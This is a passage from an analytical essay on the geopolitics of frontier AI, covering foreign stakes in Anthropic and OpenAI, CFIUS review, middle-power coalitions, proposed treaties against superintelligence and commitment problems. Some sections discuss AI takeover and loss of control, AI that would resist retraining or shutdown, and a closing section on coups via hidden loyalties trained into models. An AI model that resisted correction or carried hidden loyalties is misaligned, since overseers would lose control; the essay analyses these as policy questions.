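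Investors can make access part of a deal. In France, MGX, the state investment bank Bpifrance and Mistral AI plan a group of data centres with up to 3 gigawatts of capacity, and Mistral will get priority use of them. No investor has announced a similar promise of access from OpenAI or Anthropic for the people of the investor's own country.

Events in 2026 were a rough test of whether shares help without such a promise. In late May, MGX and QIA took part in Anthropic's $65 billion funding round. So did SK hynix and Samsung's venture arm, according to Forge Global's *anthropic stock*. The June cut-off came two weeks later and made no exception for the countries of Anthropic's shareholders.

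### Who controls the developers

Anthropic's founders and an independent trust control the company, whoever owns the shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes five classes of share:

| Class | Holder | Rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public | Profits, and 49.9% of the general vote |
| F | A company run by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote, no profits |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board, no profits |
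| N | Mainly strategic partners | Profits, no ordinary vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few matters, no profits |

A fund with 5 per cent of Anthropic's Class A shares has 2.5 per cent of the general vote, and the founders could outvote it even if it bought all of them. Amazon and Google together own 28.4 per cent of the company but have no ordinary vote, because they hold Class N shares. Any influence they have probably comes from their cloud contracts, on which Anthropic has agreed to spend more than $220 billion.

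The founders could lose their majority. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which their special share disappears. The trust would still choose most of the directors.

At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the board. SpaceX's listing in June 2026 concentrated power in Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. These structures deny control to American investors as much as to foreign ones. Millions of people around the world can share a developer's profits while a handful decide what it does, so wider ownership does little to prevent a few companies from dominating.

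Norway's experience with Tesla suggests that a small stake gives a country little influence, even when the shares carry votes. In 2025 Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owned just over 1 per cent of Tesla, voted against a pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion. Shareholders approved it with more than three quarters of the vote.

### US review of foreign investment

Foreign investors also face the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that the Treasury chairs. It can examine any deal that would give a foreigner control of an American business. A 2018 law also lets it examine smaller stakes in companies with critical technology if the investor would get a seat or observer on the board, technical information that isn't public, or a say in important decisions. The president can block a deal or order the investor to sell.

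The stakes that get past CFIUS most easily give the investor no inside information or influence, but a government would need both to keep a developer in check.

The US government has used these powers against investors from friendly countries. In 2018 President Trump stopped Broadcom, then based in Singapore, from buying the American chip designer Qualcomm. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that the Biden administration had made a venture fund owned by Saudi Arabia's state oil company sell its shares in Rain AI, a small Californian chip company. Foreign control is possible, since Mubadala got approval for GlobalFoundries, but officials would be much warier of a foreign state that tried to take over a frontier developer.

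### Financing and protecting firms at home

The same money buys much more control of companies at home than of OpenAI. In 2024 a Japanese state-backed fund bought all of JSR, a leading maker of the light-sensitive coatings used in chipmaking, for about $6 billion, a fifth of the price of 2 per cent of OpenAI. In 2025 ASML paid €1.3 billion for about 11 per cent of Mistral and a seat on its strategic committee. The same sum would buy about 0.12 per cent of OpenAI at its latest target valuation.

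A government can control what a domestic company exports without owning shares in it, as the Dutch government does by licensing ASML's exports. Public money matters more when a company is starting out, because private investors may be unwilling to fund something that will take decades. Taiwan's government provided nearly half of TSMC's starting capital in 1987, and its development fund still has a seat on the board.

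The difficulty is choosing the right company early enough. Chatham House recommends that a country concentrate its investment in one or two areas of existing strength, but admits that nobody knows which companies will be the TSMC or ASML of the 2030s. Governments also announce more than they spend. Stanciuc reports that only about €1 billion of the €30 billion in Europe's AI programme is committed.

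Screening rules let a government stop foreigners from buying a domestic AI company. Chatham House calls Google's 2014 purchase of the London AI company DeepMind, for over $500 million, a major strategic loss for Britain. The price was probably too low. It is less clear that blocking the sale would have given Britain a frontier developer today, because DeepMind needed computing power that Google could supply and few British investors would have paid for. Its researchers could also have left for California.

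Britain has given ministers the power to block or undo takeovers of AI and chip companies. In 2022 they ordered Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, to sell most of its stake in a chip factory in Newport, Wales. The order ended Chinese control of the factory, but it remained foreign-owned because the buyer, Vishay, was American. A government that wants to keep a company in domestic ownership may have to pay for it as well as block the sale.

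### The argument over Gulf money

Anthropic at first refused investment from the Gulf on moral and national security grounds. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers, but a subsidiary of Mubadala bought about $500 million worth. In July 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would now seek money from the Emirates and Qatar, according to a message published by WIRED.

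Amodei admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and said he wasn't happy about it. But he thought the region had more than $100 billion to invest, and that Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without some of it. He argued that a company can hardly operate on the principle that no bad person may ever profit from its success. He still opposed building large data centres in the Gulf, because that would put powerful hardware within reach of authoritarian governments. He also saw that investors could gain some influence if Anthropic hoped for more of their money later. He proposed that Anthropic take what it could get without conditions and refuse if investors demanded any.

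QIA invested in Anthropic that September, and MGX co-led a $30 billion round in February 2026. There is no public evidence that either fund got a concession in return. Anthropic now seems to need them less than Amodei expected. By the end of June 2026, it had raised $141 billion and still had about $131 billion, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as it offered in November. But it could need large investors again, because it has signed cloud contracts worth around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years.

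Foreign ownership spreads the gains from AI, as its supporters say, though only modestly at 2 per cent. Their claim that it also gives developers a reason to resist a cut-off is weaker. A developer that loses foreign customers loses money for all its shareholders, so it would object even if they were all American. Foreign owners strengthen its reason to object only if it wants more investment from them, and the US government can overrule the company anyway.

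Critics reply that the money speeds up the leader. Chatham House itself observes that Emirati investments help the United States reinforce its global dominance. How much they help depends on whether other investors would have provided the money anyway. So many investors were competing for Anthropic's shares that Qatar's absence would have changed little. Emirati money seems to matter more in OpenAI's latest round. Sina's *阿联酋投资者将成OpenAI最大投资方，主权基金入场* (2026) reported that Emirati investors would probably be the largest contributors, while SoftBank and others planned to invest only hundreds of millions of dollars. If so, the Emirates are speeding OpenAI up, but they are also in a good position to ask for something in return.

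MGX funds OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which may make it a little harder for any one of them to dominate the others. It backs all three for commercial reasons. Its investment chief sees them as strong in different markets, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX talks AI investment strategy, deal access*. MGX also manages money for outside investors in Asia, Europe and North America, who would object if it gave up returns to serve Emirati foreign policy.

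The moral objection is that voters in the Emirates and Qatar cannot remove their governments. If AI profits became a large part of these countries' income, their rulers would depend even less on the cooperation of the people they govern, which is one reason takeover by a small group is dangerous. The objection hardly applies to Norway, whose parliament decides how the government may spend the oil fund's returns.

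Governments can also easily seize or tax shares held by foreign investors. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised taxes on investors, including sovereign funds, from countries whose own taxes it considered unfair. Congress dropped the tax increase after a deal with the other G7 countries. A government with tens of billions of dollars in American AI companies therefore has more to lose in a dispute with the United States than one that only buys their services.

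Owning shares in AI companies can influence a country's decisions even when nobody threatens it. In November 2025, Norway's parliament suspended the ethical rules under which the country's sovereign wealth fund sells its shares in companies. The government had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, which make up a large part of the fund's value.

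An investor has the most bargaining power before it pays. Afterwards, a fund can't take its money back from OpenAI, though it can sell its shares, if it finds a buyer, or stay out of the next funding round. A country that hosts a data centre keeps more leverage, because it can still cut off the electricity years later. If the United Arab Emirates wants guaranteed access to OpenAI's models, it should get that written into the contract before it invests.

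## Forming coalitions and making agreements last

Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates mostly negotiate with the United States on their own, and each would suffer badly in a serious dispute. They might do better in a coalition, but it would have to survive American attempts to split it, and any concessions it won would have to last after the United States stopped needing its members.

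### Sharing the cost of retaliation

Suppose three countries each supply something that the leading AI country needs, and secure access to frontier models is worth 10 to each of them. If any of them withhold supplies to get it, the leader retaliates, for example with tariffs, causing losses of 25 in total. A supplier that acts alone gains access but bears all the losses, so it ends up 15 worse off. If all three act together and split the losses equally, each loses about 8.3 and ends up about 1.7 better off.

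A supplier would gain more by staying out if the other two still won access for everyone, because it would get the full 10 and pay nothing. But the other two would lose 2.5 each, so they would probably give up. The coalition needs all three, which gives each a reason to join.

It also lets the leader break the coalition with a small side payment. The leader can offer one member a payment worth 2, which is more than the 1.7 that member would gain by staying. Once that member leaves, the other two give up as well, and the leader escapes a demand worth 30 to the suppliers.

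With five members, each would pay 5 for a net gain of 5, and the coalition would still be worthwhile for the rest if two left. The leader would have to pay more to break it up. But a member could now leave without ending the coalition, and would then gain 10 instead of 5. If two members left, the remaining three would again be willing to leave for a payment of 2.

A coalition can sometimes prevent this by keeping the benefits for its members. A coalition of chip suppliers can't reserve access to American models for its members, because the US government decides who gets access and can offer it to countries that stay out. In June 2026, while Anthropic's best models were offline, the G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give chosen foreign countries or companies access to advanced American models, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening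 access*. If Washington chose the partners, it could easily use the scheme to reward countries for staying out of a coalition, though there is no evidence that American officials meant to divide their allies.

Members could respond by punishing anyone who left. If a departing member lost 3 in trade with the other two, the leader would have to offer it more than 4.7. Members might also have to compensate whoever suffered most, because the leader need not spread its retaliation evenly. Suppose it aimed 20 of the 25 at the Netherlands and 2.5 each at Japan and South Korea. The Netherlands would lose 10 overall, and the other two would gain 7.5 each. If they each paid the Netherlands 5.5, it would gain 1 and they would gain 2 each. Britain or Canada could also contribute to this compensation, although neither controls an important chokepoint.

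The result depends heavily on the assumption that retaliation costs the members 25 in total. If the leader could impose a cost of 25 on each member, acting together would save them nothing. But tariffs on three countries cost the leader's own consumers more than tariffs on one, which puts some limit on retaliation. A coalition's threat should also work better than a single supplier's, since the leader would have to replace several inputs at once.

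### What members commit to

No existing grouping obliges its members to withhold anything from a country that uses AI to dominate others.

| Grouping | Members | Commitment | Penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 20 countries and the president of the European Commission | Support for testing, common standards and talks on an international institution | None |
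| Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration | The United States and nine partners | Protection of supply chains, and working groups | None |
| Capability club (proposal) | The EU and other middle powers | Shared research and computing power | Not specified |
| Pooled chokepoints (proposal) | Chip suppliers and other middle powers | Joint bargaining for access to frontier models | Not specified |
| Agreement against superintelligence (proposal) | Countries with at least 20% of world output and population | Trade restrictions and escalating sanctions | Possibly very heavy |

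Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September 2026. It asks companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It also asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds.

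The leaders didn't call for slower development, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* pointed out. They also didn't specify the thresholds, create an agency or set up compulsory testing, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls the statement "just a call to action", but says it may show that middle powers are building the networks they need to coordinate.

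Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argued that European and American authorities could already restrain the companies by enforcing existing laws, with prison sentences for executives and fines in the billions. The signatories could also have threatened to use what they control, but the text doesn't mention chips or chipmaking machines, even though the Dutch prime minister signed it.

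### Who stayed out

*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India, South Korea, Italy and Poland had not signed when the statement appeared. Taiwan isn't on the list of signatories either, so the Netherlands was the only one of the four main chip-supplying countries to sign.

Most of the absent governments gave no public reason. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted that the French minister responsible for AI hadn't commented, and warned against treating a missing signature as opposition. Britain and France may have preferred initiatives of their own. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, had said he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

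Emmanuel Macron held his own remote meeting of governments and companies on 9 November, which produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The call cites the September statement and promises a common framework for evaluating frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed it and promised to build in ways to shut their models down. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA still thinks it lacks strong enforcement. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took part and supported more technical cooperation, but stressed that states could supervise models in different ways.

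American opposition is better documented. France had tried to set up a G7 group that would test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. The French minister told her country's Senate that six of the seven governments were prepared to make a joint statement, but the United States wasn't and asked them to wait for its own assessment. A White House official called the plan vague and worried about bureaucracy (UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026)). Stubb seems to have expected this sort of reaction. He would like a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the body just for being part of the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*.

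Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that countries between the two superpowers often delay commitments because they don't know which technology or set of rules will prevail, and they could lose access to chips or markets by choosing early. This may explain why South Korea and India didn't sign. Tran includes Singapore in this group, and Singapore did sign, but a statement without obligations hardly limits its choices, while a binding coalition would. Each country may be wise to keep its options open, but a coalition can't make a credible threat if its members do so.

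Some governments are working in pairs instead. Britain and Norway agreed on 12 November to "explore" cooperation on computing, defence and AI security, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*.

### A supply-chain coalition led by the United States

Pax Silica, launched in December 2025, is the US State Department's main initiative on AI supply chains. Its aims include protecting sensitive technology and reducing "coercive dependencies", and it encourages joint investment in areas from minerals to data centres, according to Evertiq's *US launches “Pax Silica” initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026). Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* says the members seem to have been picked for what they can provide. Japan and South Korea make chips, for example, and Australia has minerals.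 At least three members have committed money from their sovereign wealth funds.

Some governments were cautious at first. In February 2026, Canada, the Netherlands, the European Union and Taiwan were taking part in Pax Silica but had not signed its founding declaration (Sengupta, 2026, *'Historic milestone': India-US sign declaration on key AI initiative 'Pax Silica'*). By 25 June, the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway were members (The National, 2026, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*). That day, 35 countries signed a declaration on the opportunities of AI while Anthropic's two best models were still offline. The June order had made no exception for Japan and South Korea, which had signed the founding declaration months earlier.

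On 15 November the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. UA.News' *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration* reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow within about a week. The full text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), defines the technologies and infrastructure that members should protect and provides for working groups. It recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but doesn't commit the United States to giving anyone access to its models. It covers theft, disruption and control by hostile actors, but has no rule against one member cutting off another.

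Pax Silica includes most of the suppliers a chokepoint coalition would need, but the United States organises it. Members agree to diversify their supply chains, which would protect them against another Chinese ban on gallium. Diversification could also give the United States a second source for things it now buys from one ally, and so reduce that ally's leverage. Australia, Singapore and the Emirates signed both the Pax Silica declaration and the call for control, so they evidently see no conflict between asking for oversight of American models and helping to secure American supply chains.

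### A club that shares, or a coalition that threatens

The European Council on Foreign Relations wants the EU to start a "capability club" with countries such as Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Members would do research together and share computers. The EU would let other members use its planned AI gigafactories in return for money and time on their own machines, such as Britain's AI Research Resource. The club would also export AI to poorer countries that now have to choose between American and Chinese systems. It would leave regulation for later, because Japan, India and most other middle powers are currently more interested in innovation.

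This kind of club limits free riding fairly well because members produce the benefit themselves and can keep it from outsiders. A country that left would lose its computing time. But members have little to share until the EU builds its gigafactories. The club would give its members a better outside option without threatening anyone.

In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj responded to Leicht's essay on a jointly built frontier model with a cheaper and more confrontational proposal. Middle powers would first pool their chokepoints and bargain for access to American models. Judith Dada had outlined such a coalition in the Economist after the loss of Fable. The Netherlands would bring ASML, South Korea its memory chips and Japan its chipmaking equipment. Canada and Norway would add energy, Germany industrial data, and Britain talent and security expertise.

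guywj accepts that ASML alone has given the Netherlands almost no influence over the United States, but thinks that several countries together could withstand American pressure better. Holding them together would be as hard as it would be for a joint model, but the chokepoints already exist. If the coalition failed, its members would have avoided spending $500 billion on a model that might have failed too, and if it survived, they could go on to build one.

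This understates the harm from failure. The members might already have suffered retaliation, and American companies would have learned to look for other suppliers, as South Korean chipmakers did after Japan's export curbs in 2019. The inputs also differ greatly in how much leverage they provide. The United States could replace Norwegian electricity much more easily than South Korean memory, so Norway would help mainly by sharing the burden of retaliation.

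### The Vassal's Wager

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a paper from late 2025, describes a bleak future if middle powers don't work together. It assumes that once AI does most AI research, AI capabilities will determine almost everything else. In this scenario, the United States and China race, with heavy state support, to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

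The race can end in three ways: one country gains a decisive strategic advantage over all others, people permanently lose control of the AI, or a country that is falling behind attacks the leader's AI programme and starts a major war. Such an attack is more likely if progress is predictable or easy to observe, because the lagging country can then see that it is about to lose.

A middle power has little chance of winning the AI race and can't stop it alone, so it may side with one superpower and hope that its patron respects its sovereignty afterwards. Researchers have called this strategy the "Vassal's Wager". For it to succeed, the patron has to win, keep control of its AI, avoid a devastating war and then leave its ally alone. If the patron had a 60 per cent chance of winning, and each later step had an 80 per cent chance of going well, the ally would keep its sovereignty only 31 per cent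 of the time. These numbers are invented to illustrate that the strategy can be likely to fail even if each step is likely to go well.

Japan and South Korea, which depend on American protection, have arguably made part of this bet already. It may be reasonable if every alternative is worse, but an ally would have no recourse if its protector changed its mind.

The model is less convincing if military power doesn't follow so directly from better AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that a decisive advantage may not be technically possible, because the leader would also have to limit the damage from a retaliatory strike to a level it could accept. A middle power might then keep some protection, especially if it or an ally had nuclear weapons. The model's developers also accept that outcomes are harder to predict if AI stops improving before it automates research.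 Even then, they expect middle powers to lose diplomatic influence if companies based in the superpowers automate much of their economies.

### A binding agreement against superintelligence

The same researchers later proposed that middle powers form a coalition to stop anyone, including the superpowers, from developing superintelligence. The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population, so early signatories would not have to confront a superpower before the coalition was large enough to influence it.

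By a rough count, the 20 countries behind the September statement have about 15 per cent of world output but only 6 per cent of the world's people. India would take them past the population threshold, but it didn't sign even that non-binding text. The thresholds don't measure leverage very well, because a group could meet both without Taiwan, Japan or South Korea and would then struggle to restrict the supply of chips.

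Members would accept a verification system like the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They would put pressure on countries outside it in steps:

1. Members control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them.
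2. If a country pursues dangerous AI research outside the verification system, they tighten the export controls.
3. They then impose targeted sanctions, followed by broad embargoes.
4. If the research continues, they isolate the country economically.
5. In extreme cases, members may claim a right of self-defence, on the grounds that the research amounts to an imminent armed attack.

The agreement would specify in advance which research triggers which step, and all members would act at the same time. Outsiders would know what to expect and would have to spread any retaliation over the whole coalition. The researchers hope that the United States or China would eventually join to put pressure on the other, leaving the last country outside almost completely isolated.

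The import restrictions would be hard for members to accept. Governments that protested when they lost Fable would have to give up American models voluntarily. They would do so only if they believed that superintelligence threatened their survival, and the researchers acknowledge that the plan depends on this belief.

The United States could also offer each member a separate deal. The researchers admit that their first version didn't address this, and they suggest very heavy penalties for leaving. Such penalties would make members harder to bribe, but also make governments more reluctant to join.

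Sanctions may fail when they matter most. As the researchers acknowledge, a superpower that expected to have superintelligence within months might accept enormous temporary losses. The final step, an attack by middle powers, isn't very credible either, because both superpowers could deter it with nuclear weapons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treats limited military action as a last resort and requires a review to prevent abuse, but the review wouldn't protect the attackers from retaliation.

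It is also unclear whether anyone could check compliance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats this as a key issue for any international halt, along with whether states would accept the monitoring required. Proposals to put AI under an international agency face some of the same obstacles as earlier plans to control atomic energy.

A successful agreement would stop any country from gaining dominance through superintelligence, but it would do less to stop a small group from using weaker, still-permitted AI to take over a government.

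### Promises the leader no longer needs to keep

A coalition that wins access may later lose it, because its members supply chips now while the leader promises access for years to come. Suppose the suppliers' cooperation is worth 50 to the leader in the first year, and that this value falls by 10 each year as the leader opens its own factories. If breaking the promise would gain the leader 25 a year, it will keep the promise for three years and break it in the fourth, when cooperation is worth only 20. Suppliers that foresee this should value the promise at three years of access, even if the contract runs longer.

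This is a commitment problem. Patell and Guest study a related one, in which the United States tries to convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Much of the analysis also applies to allies.

Agreements are hard to enforce partly because a shift in power changes how much a penalty hurts. Suppose the United States deposited $300 billion that it would forfeit if it broke an agreement. That is about 1 per cent of its annual output today. If AI let its economy double ten times, the same sum would be about 0.001 per cent. A government planning to break the agreement could comply until its economy had grown that much, then lose almost nothing relative to its output.

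Decision-makers may also be replaced, or may want different things once dominance is within reach. Public promises help only if someone will punish a government for breaking them. American voters might not punish theirs, particularly if they benefited from the broken promise, and foreign governments can do so only if the United States still needs something from them.

Some promises only need to last for a limited time. A supplier that expects to catch up in ten years needs protection for ten years. Patell and Guest think restraint is also more believable when nobody knows whether a decisive advantage is possible, because a modest assurance may then be enough to prevent a war. But a country giving up its only leverage would probably want more than that.

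### Making the promises last

Forethought would prefer the dependence never to end. If middle powers keep their access to frontier AI and go on building factories, robots, batteries and chips, they may stay strong enough not to need a special promise. Suppliers can't recall chips they have already shipped, but they can deliver in instalments and make each one conditional on continued access. This protection lasts only while the leader needs the next shipment, and very fast growth could leave time for only a few instalments.

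As a fallback, middle powers could demand that the United States design superintelligence to refuse to help subjugate other states. The United States could still defend itself and grow as rich as it liked. In Forethought's optimistic case, the United States would give up very little, because controlling other countries isn't an important American goal, and it would gain their cooperation. But those countries could still fall far behind economically. To prevent that, the systems might also have to be designed to guarantee them equal access to frontier AI.

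The refusal would be difficult to make permanent. American officials could retrain the AI, switch it off, replace it with a stronger model, change the law or destroy the data centres that run it. A binding design would have to withstand all of this, so the United States would be permanently handing over political and military power to AI. Forethought concedes that this might seem insane to Americans. It thinks a gradual handover is more realistic, with no clear moment at which people lose the ability to take back control.

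Forethought also suggests that, at a much later stage, allies could have an agreed ability to disable American data centres if the United States withdrew their access. This might keep the promise enforceable after the allies had lost their other leverage, but any American government would find it very hard to accept.

Forethought has serious doubts about verification. Inspectors might be able to confirm how a developer had trained a model, but they would also have to establish that no combination of people and other AI systems could overpower it, which is more like predicting "who would win this civil war" than checking a technical property. Tran argues that middle powers can gain influence by certifying and auditing AI when the superpowers can't verify each other's claims. South Korea or Singapore might be able to certify and audit a model's written rules and its behaviour in tests, but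 neither could certify that the US government would never replace the model.

While the United States still needs middle powers, they could start with smaller demands. Forethought recommends asking for transparency about the specifications of powerful AI systems that the US government uses, and arguing that military AI should obey international law. A later government could rewrite those specifications, but if it had to publish the changes, allies would get some warning while they could still delay a shipment.

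## Whether spreading power makes the world safer

If the suppliers, hosts and investors succeeded, and several countries stayed strong enough to check the United States and China, no single state could dominate the world. But wars might be more frequent and dangerous technology harder to control. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's plan for middle powers, lists arguments on both sides. He admits he is biased because he lives in Britain and doesn't want it to become a supplicant of the United States.

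### When one failure is enough

If one country dominates the world and its political system fails, nobody outside it can limit the damage. Suppose each of three great powers has a 20 per cent chance of becoming a lasting dictatorship this century. If one of them dominates everyone else, the world has a 20 per cent chance of ending up under a lasting dictatorship. If all three stay independent and their fates are unrelated, the chance that all three become lasting dictatorships is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent.

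However, the chance that at least one of the three fails is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent. Other countries can tolerate that if the dictatorship mostly harms its own people, but not if one government can kill people everywhere. Suppose five countries can make an engineered pathogen, and each has a 2 per cent chance of releasing it, by accident or on purpose. The chance of at least one release is 9.6 per cent, compared with 2 per cent if only one country could make one. Spreading power therefore makes worldwide tyranny less likely, but it makes disasters that a single government can cause more likely.

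The 0.8 per cent figure is too optimistic, because political systems don't fail independently. Seva Gunitsky, a political scientist, argues that the twentieth century's waves of democracy and dictatorship followed sudden shifts in power among the leading states. Democracy spread after 1918, 1945 and 1989, and fascism spread as Germany rose in the 1930s. If the failure of the largest power raised the risk for each of the other two to 60 per cent, the chance that all three failed would be 7.2 per cent. This is still much lower than 20 per cent, but allies that run their public services on American models might find it especially hard to resist a dictatorship in Washington.

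Davidson thinks many middle-power democracies look more robust than American democracy. He also expects them to favour democracy and free markets in the United States, because they would want a reliable ally and several developers competing to sell them cheap access to AI. How they could promote either is less clear, since American voters tend to resent foreign advice. With several strong countries, people could also compare different ways of governing a society in which machines do most of the work. That benefit would shrink if military competition forced every country to adopt the same institutions.

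He also suggests that countries forced to bargain with one another appeal to shared moral norms, so their agreements reflect their better values. But bargaining among several powers mainly protects the ones doing the bargaining. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, the European powers promised to protect Africans' welfare and suppress slavery while they agreed on rules for colonising the continent, and no African state took part.

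### One, two or many great powers

Scholars have argued since at least the 1960s about how many great powers keep the peace best. Karl Deutsch and David Singer favoured many, because with five great powers, each can give a rival only about a quarter of its attention, so no single hostility is likely to dominate its policy. Kenneth Waltz preferred two, because each knows where the threat comes from and neither depends much on its allies. In 1914, when there were more than two great powers, Germany backed Austria-Hungary partly because it needed to keep its main ally. Five powers also form ten pairs that might go to war, compared with one pair for two powers.

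Others prefer a single leader. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that controls on chip exports could, at least for a time, produce a unipolar world in which only the United States and its allies had the most powerful models. William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that American dominance was peaceful because no other state could hope to win a contest for leadership. Nuno Monteiro replied in 2011 that a dominant power still fights smaller states that resist it. By then, the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended.

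The historical data don't settle whether spreading power makes the world safer. In a 1972 study of wars among major powers, Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey found that a more equal distribution of power was associated with less war in the nineteenth century and more war in the twentieth. There have been very few systems of great powers to compare, and nuclear weapons changed the most recent ones.

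Other researchers argue that war is most likely while the balance of power is shifting, particularly when a rising state is about to overtake the leader. This research seems more relevant to AI, which could shift the balance within years. A state that expects to be helpless soon would have a motive to attack while it still can. Guaranteeing countries access to AI would weaken their motive to attack. But chips that helped a challenger catch up with the leader could bring on the dangerous period.

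Davidson also recommends that middle powers maintain nuclear forces able to survive a first strike, to give them leverage. Britain and France already have such forces. In South Korea, polls regularly find about 70 per cent support for national nuclear weapons, and a government that saw its leverage from chips running out might be tempted to build them. Every new arsenal would add another chain of command that could misread a warning.

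### Races and hasty delegation

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a race to build AI in which teams can go faster by neglecting safety. Each team has an ability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. If the AI is unsafe, the result is a disaster and every team gets 0. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, so e measures how much the teams mind losing.

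If all the teams know one another's abilities, the leader can choose a safety level of up to

s = Δ / e

where Δ is its lead in ability over the second team, and s can't exceed 1. At any higher level, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety enough to win. With a lead of 0.2 and e at 1, the winner's AI is safe only 20 per cent of the time. If another team reduces the lead to 0.1, this falls to 10 per cent. If instead e falls to 0.5 and the lead stays at 0.2, it rises to 40 per cent.

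In this model, a country that sells electricity or memory chips doesn't add a team to the race. Middle powers that jointly built a frontier model would add one, but this would increase the danger only if their model came close to the leader's. Middle powers could also make the race safer by lowering e, for example by helping to negotiate guarantees for whoever loses. But the teams nearest the front are American and Chinese, so the US and Chinese governments would have to accept those guarantees.

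Competition also encourages governments to hand decisions to AI before they know it is safe. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. A government that expects its rivals' AI to react within seconds may decide it has no time for a person to check such a warning. A dominant power would feel less pressure to delegate, but if it did so carelessly, no other country could stop it.

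Several strong countries could also press the leaders in AI to slow down. Countries without nuclear weapons have done something similar. Ireland began campaigning at the United Nations in 1958 for an agreement to stop their spread, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature ten years later. The campaign succeeded largely because the United States and the Soviet Union also wanted an agreement.

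Middle powers have no frontier lead to lose in a slowdown, so they can support one more easily than the leaders can. But taking part in the AI industry gives some of them a financial reason not to support one. South Korea would sell less memory, and a country that hosts data centres might find them half empty. Davidson adds that alerting middle powers to superintelligence could speed up its development.

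### Weapons that favour the attacker

Some weapons are much easier to use than to defend against. A government or group that released an engineered pathogen could kill people around the world before anyone had a vaccine. As more governments and companies have AI that can help design such a pathogen, it becomes harder to stop someone reckless from getting that help.

Rivalry between states makes bans on weapons of mass destruction difficult to enforce. The United States gave up its biological weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning these weapons, then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. A single dominant power could probably have insisted on inspections, but dominance doesn't guarantee control. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, when the United States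 had no serious rival.

Selling chips or hosting data centres spreads this danger less than publishing powerful models does. A country that hosts a data centre can require the operator to screen requests and keep records, but nobody can take back an open-weight model once a terrorist has downloaded it. A middle power might reasonably want open-weight models for hospitals and tax offices while opposing the release of models that greatly help with biological weapons.

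### Foreign restraint on a small group

Even in a world with several centres of power, a small group could control a leading state. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. People inside an AI company could train hidden loyalties into models that the government then adopts. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons.

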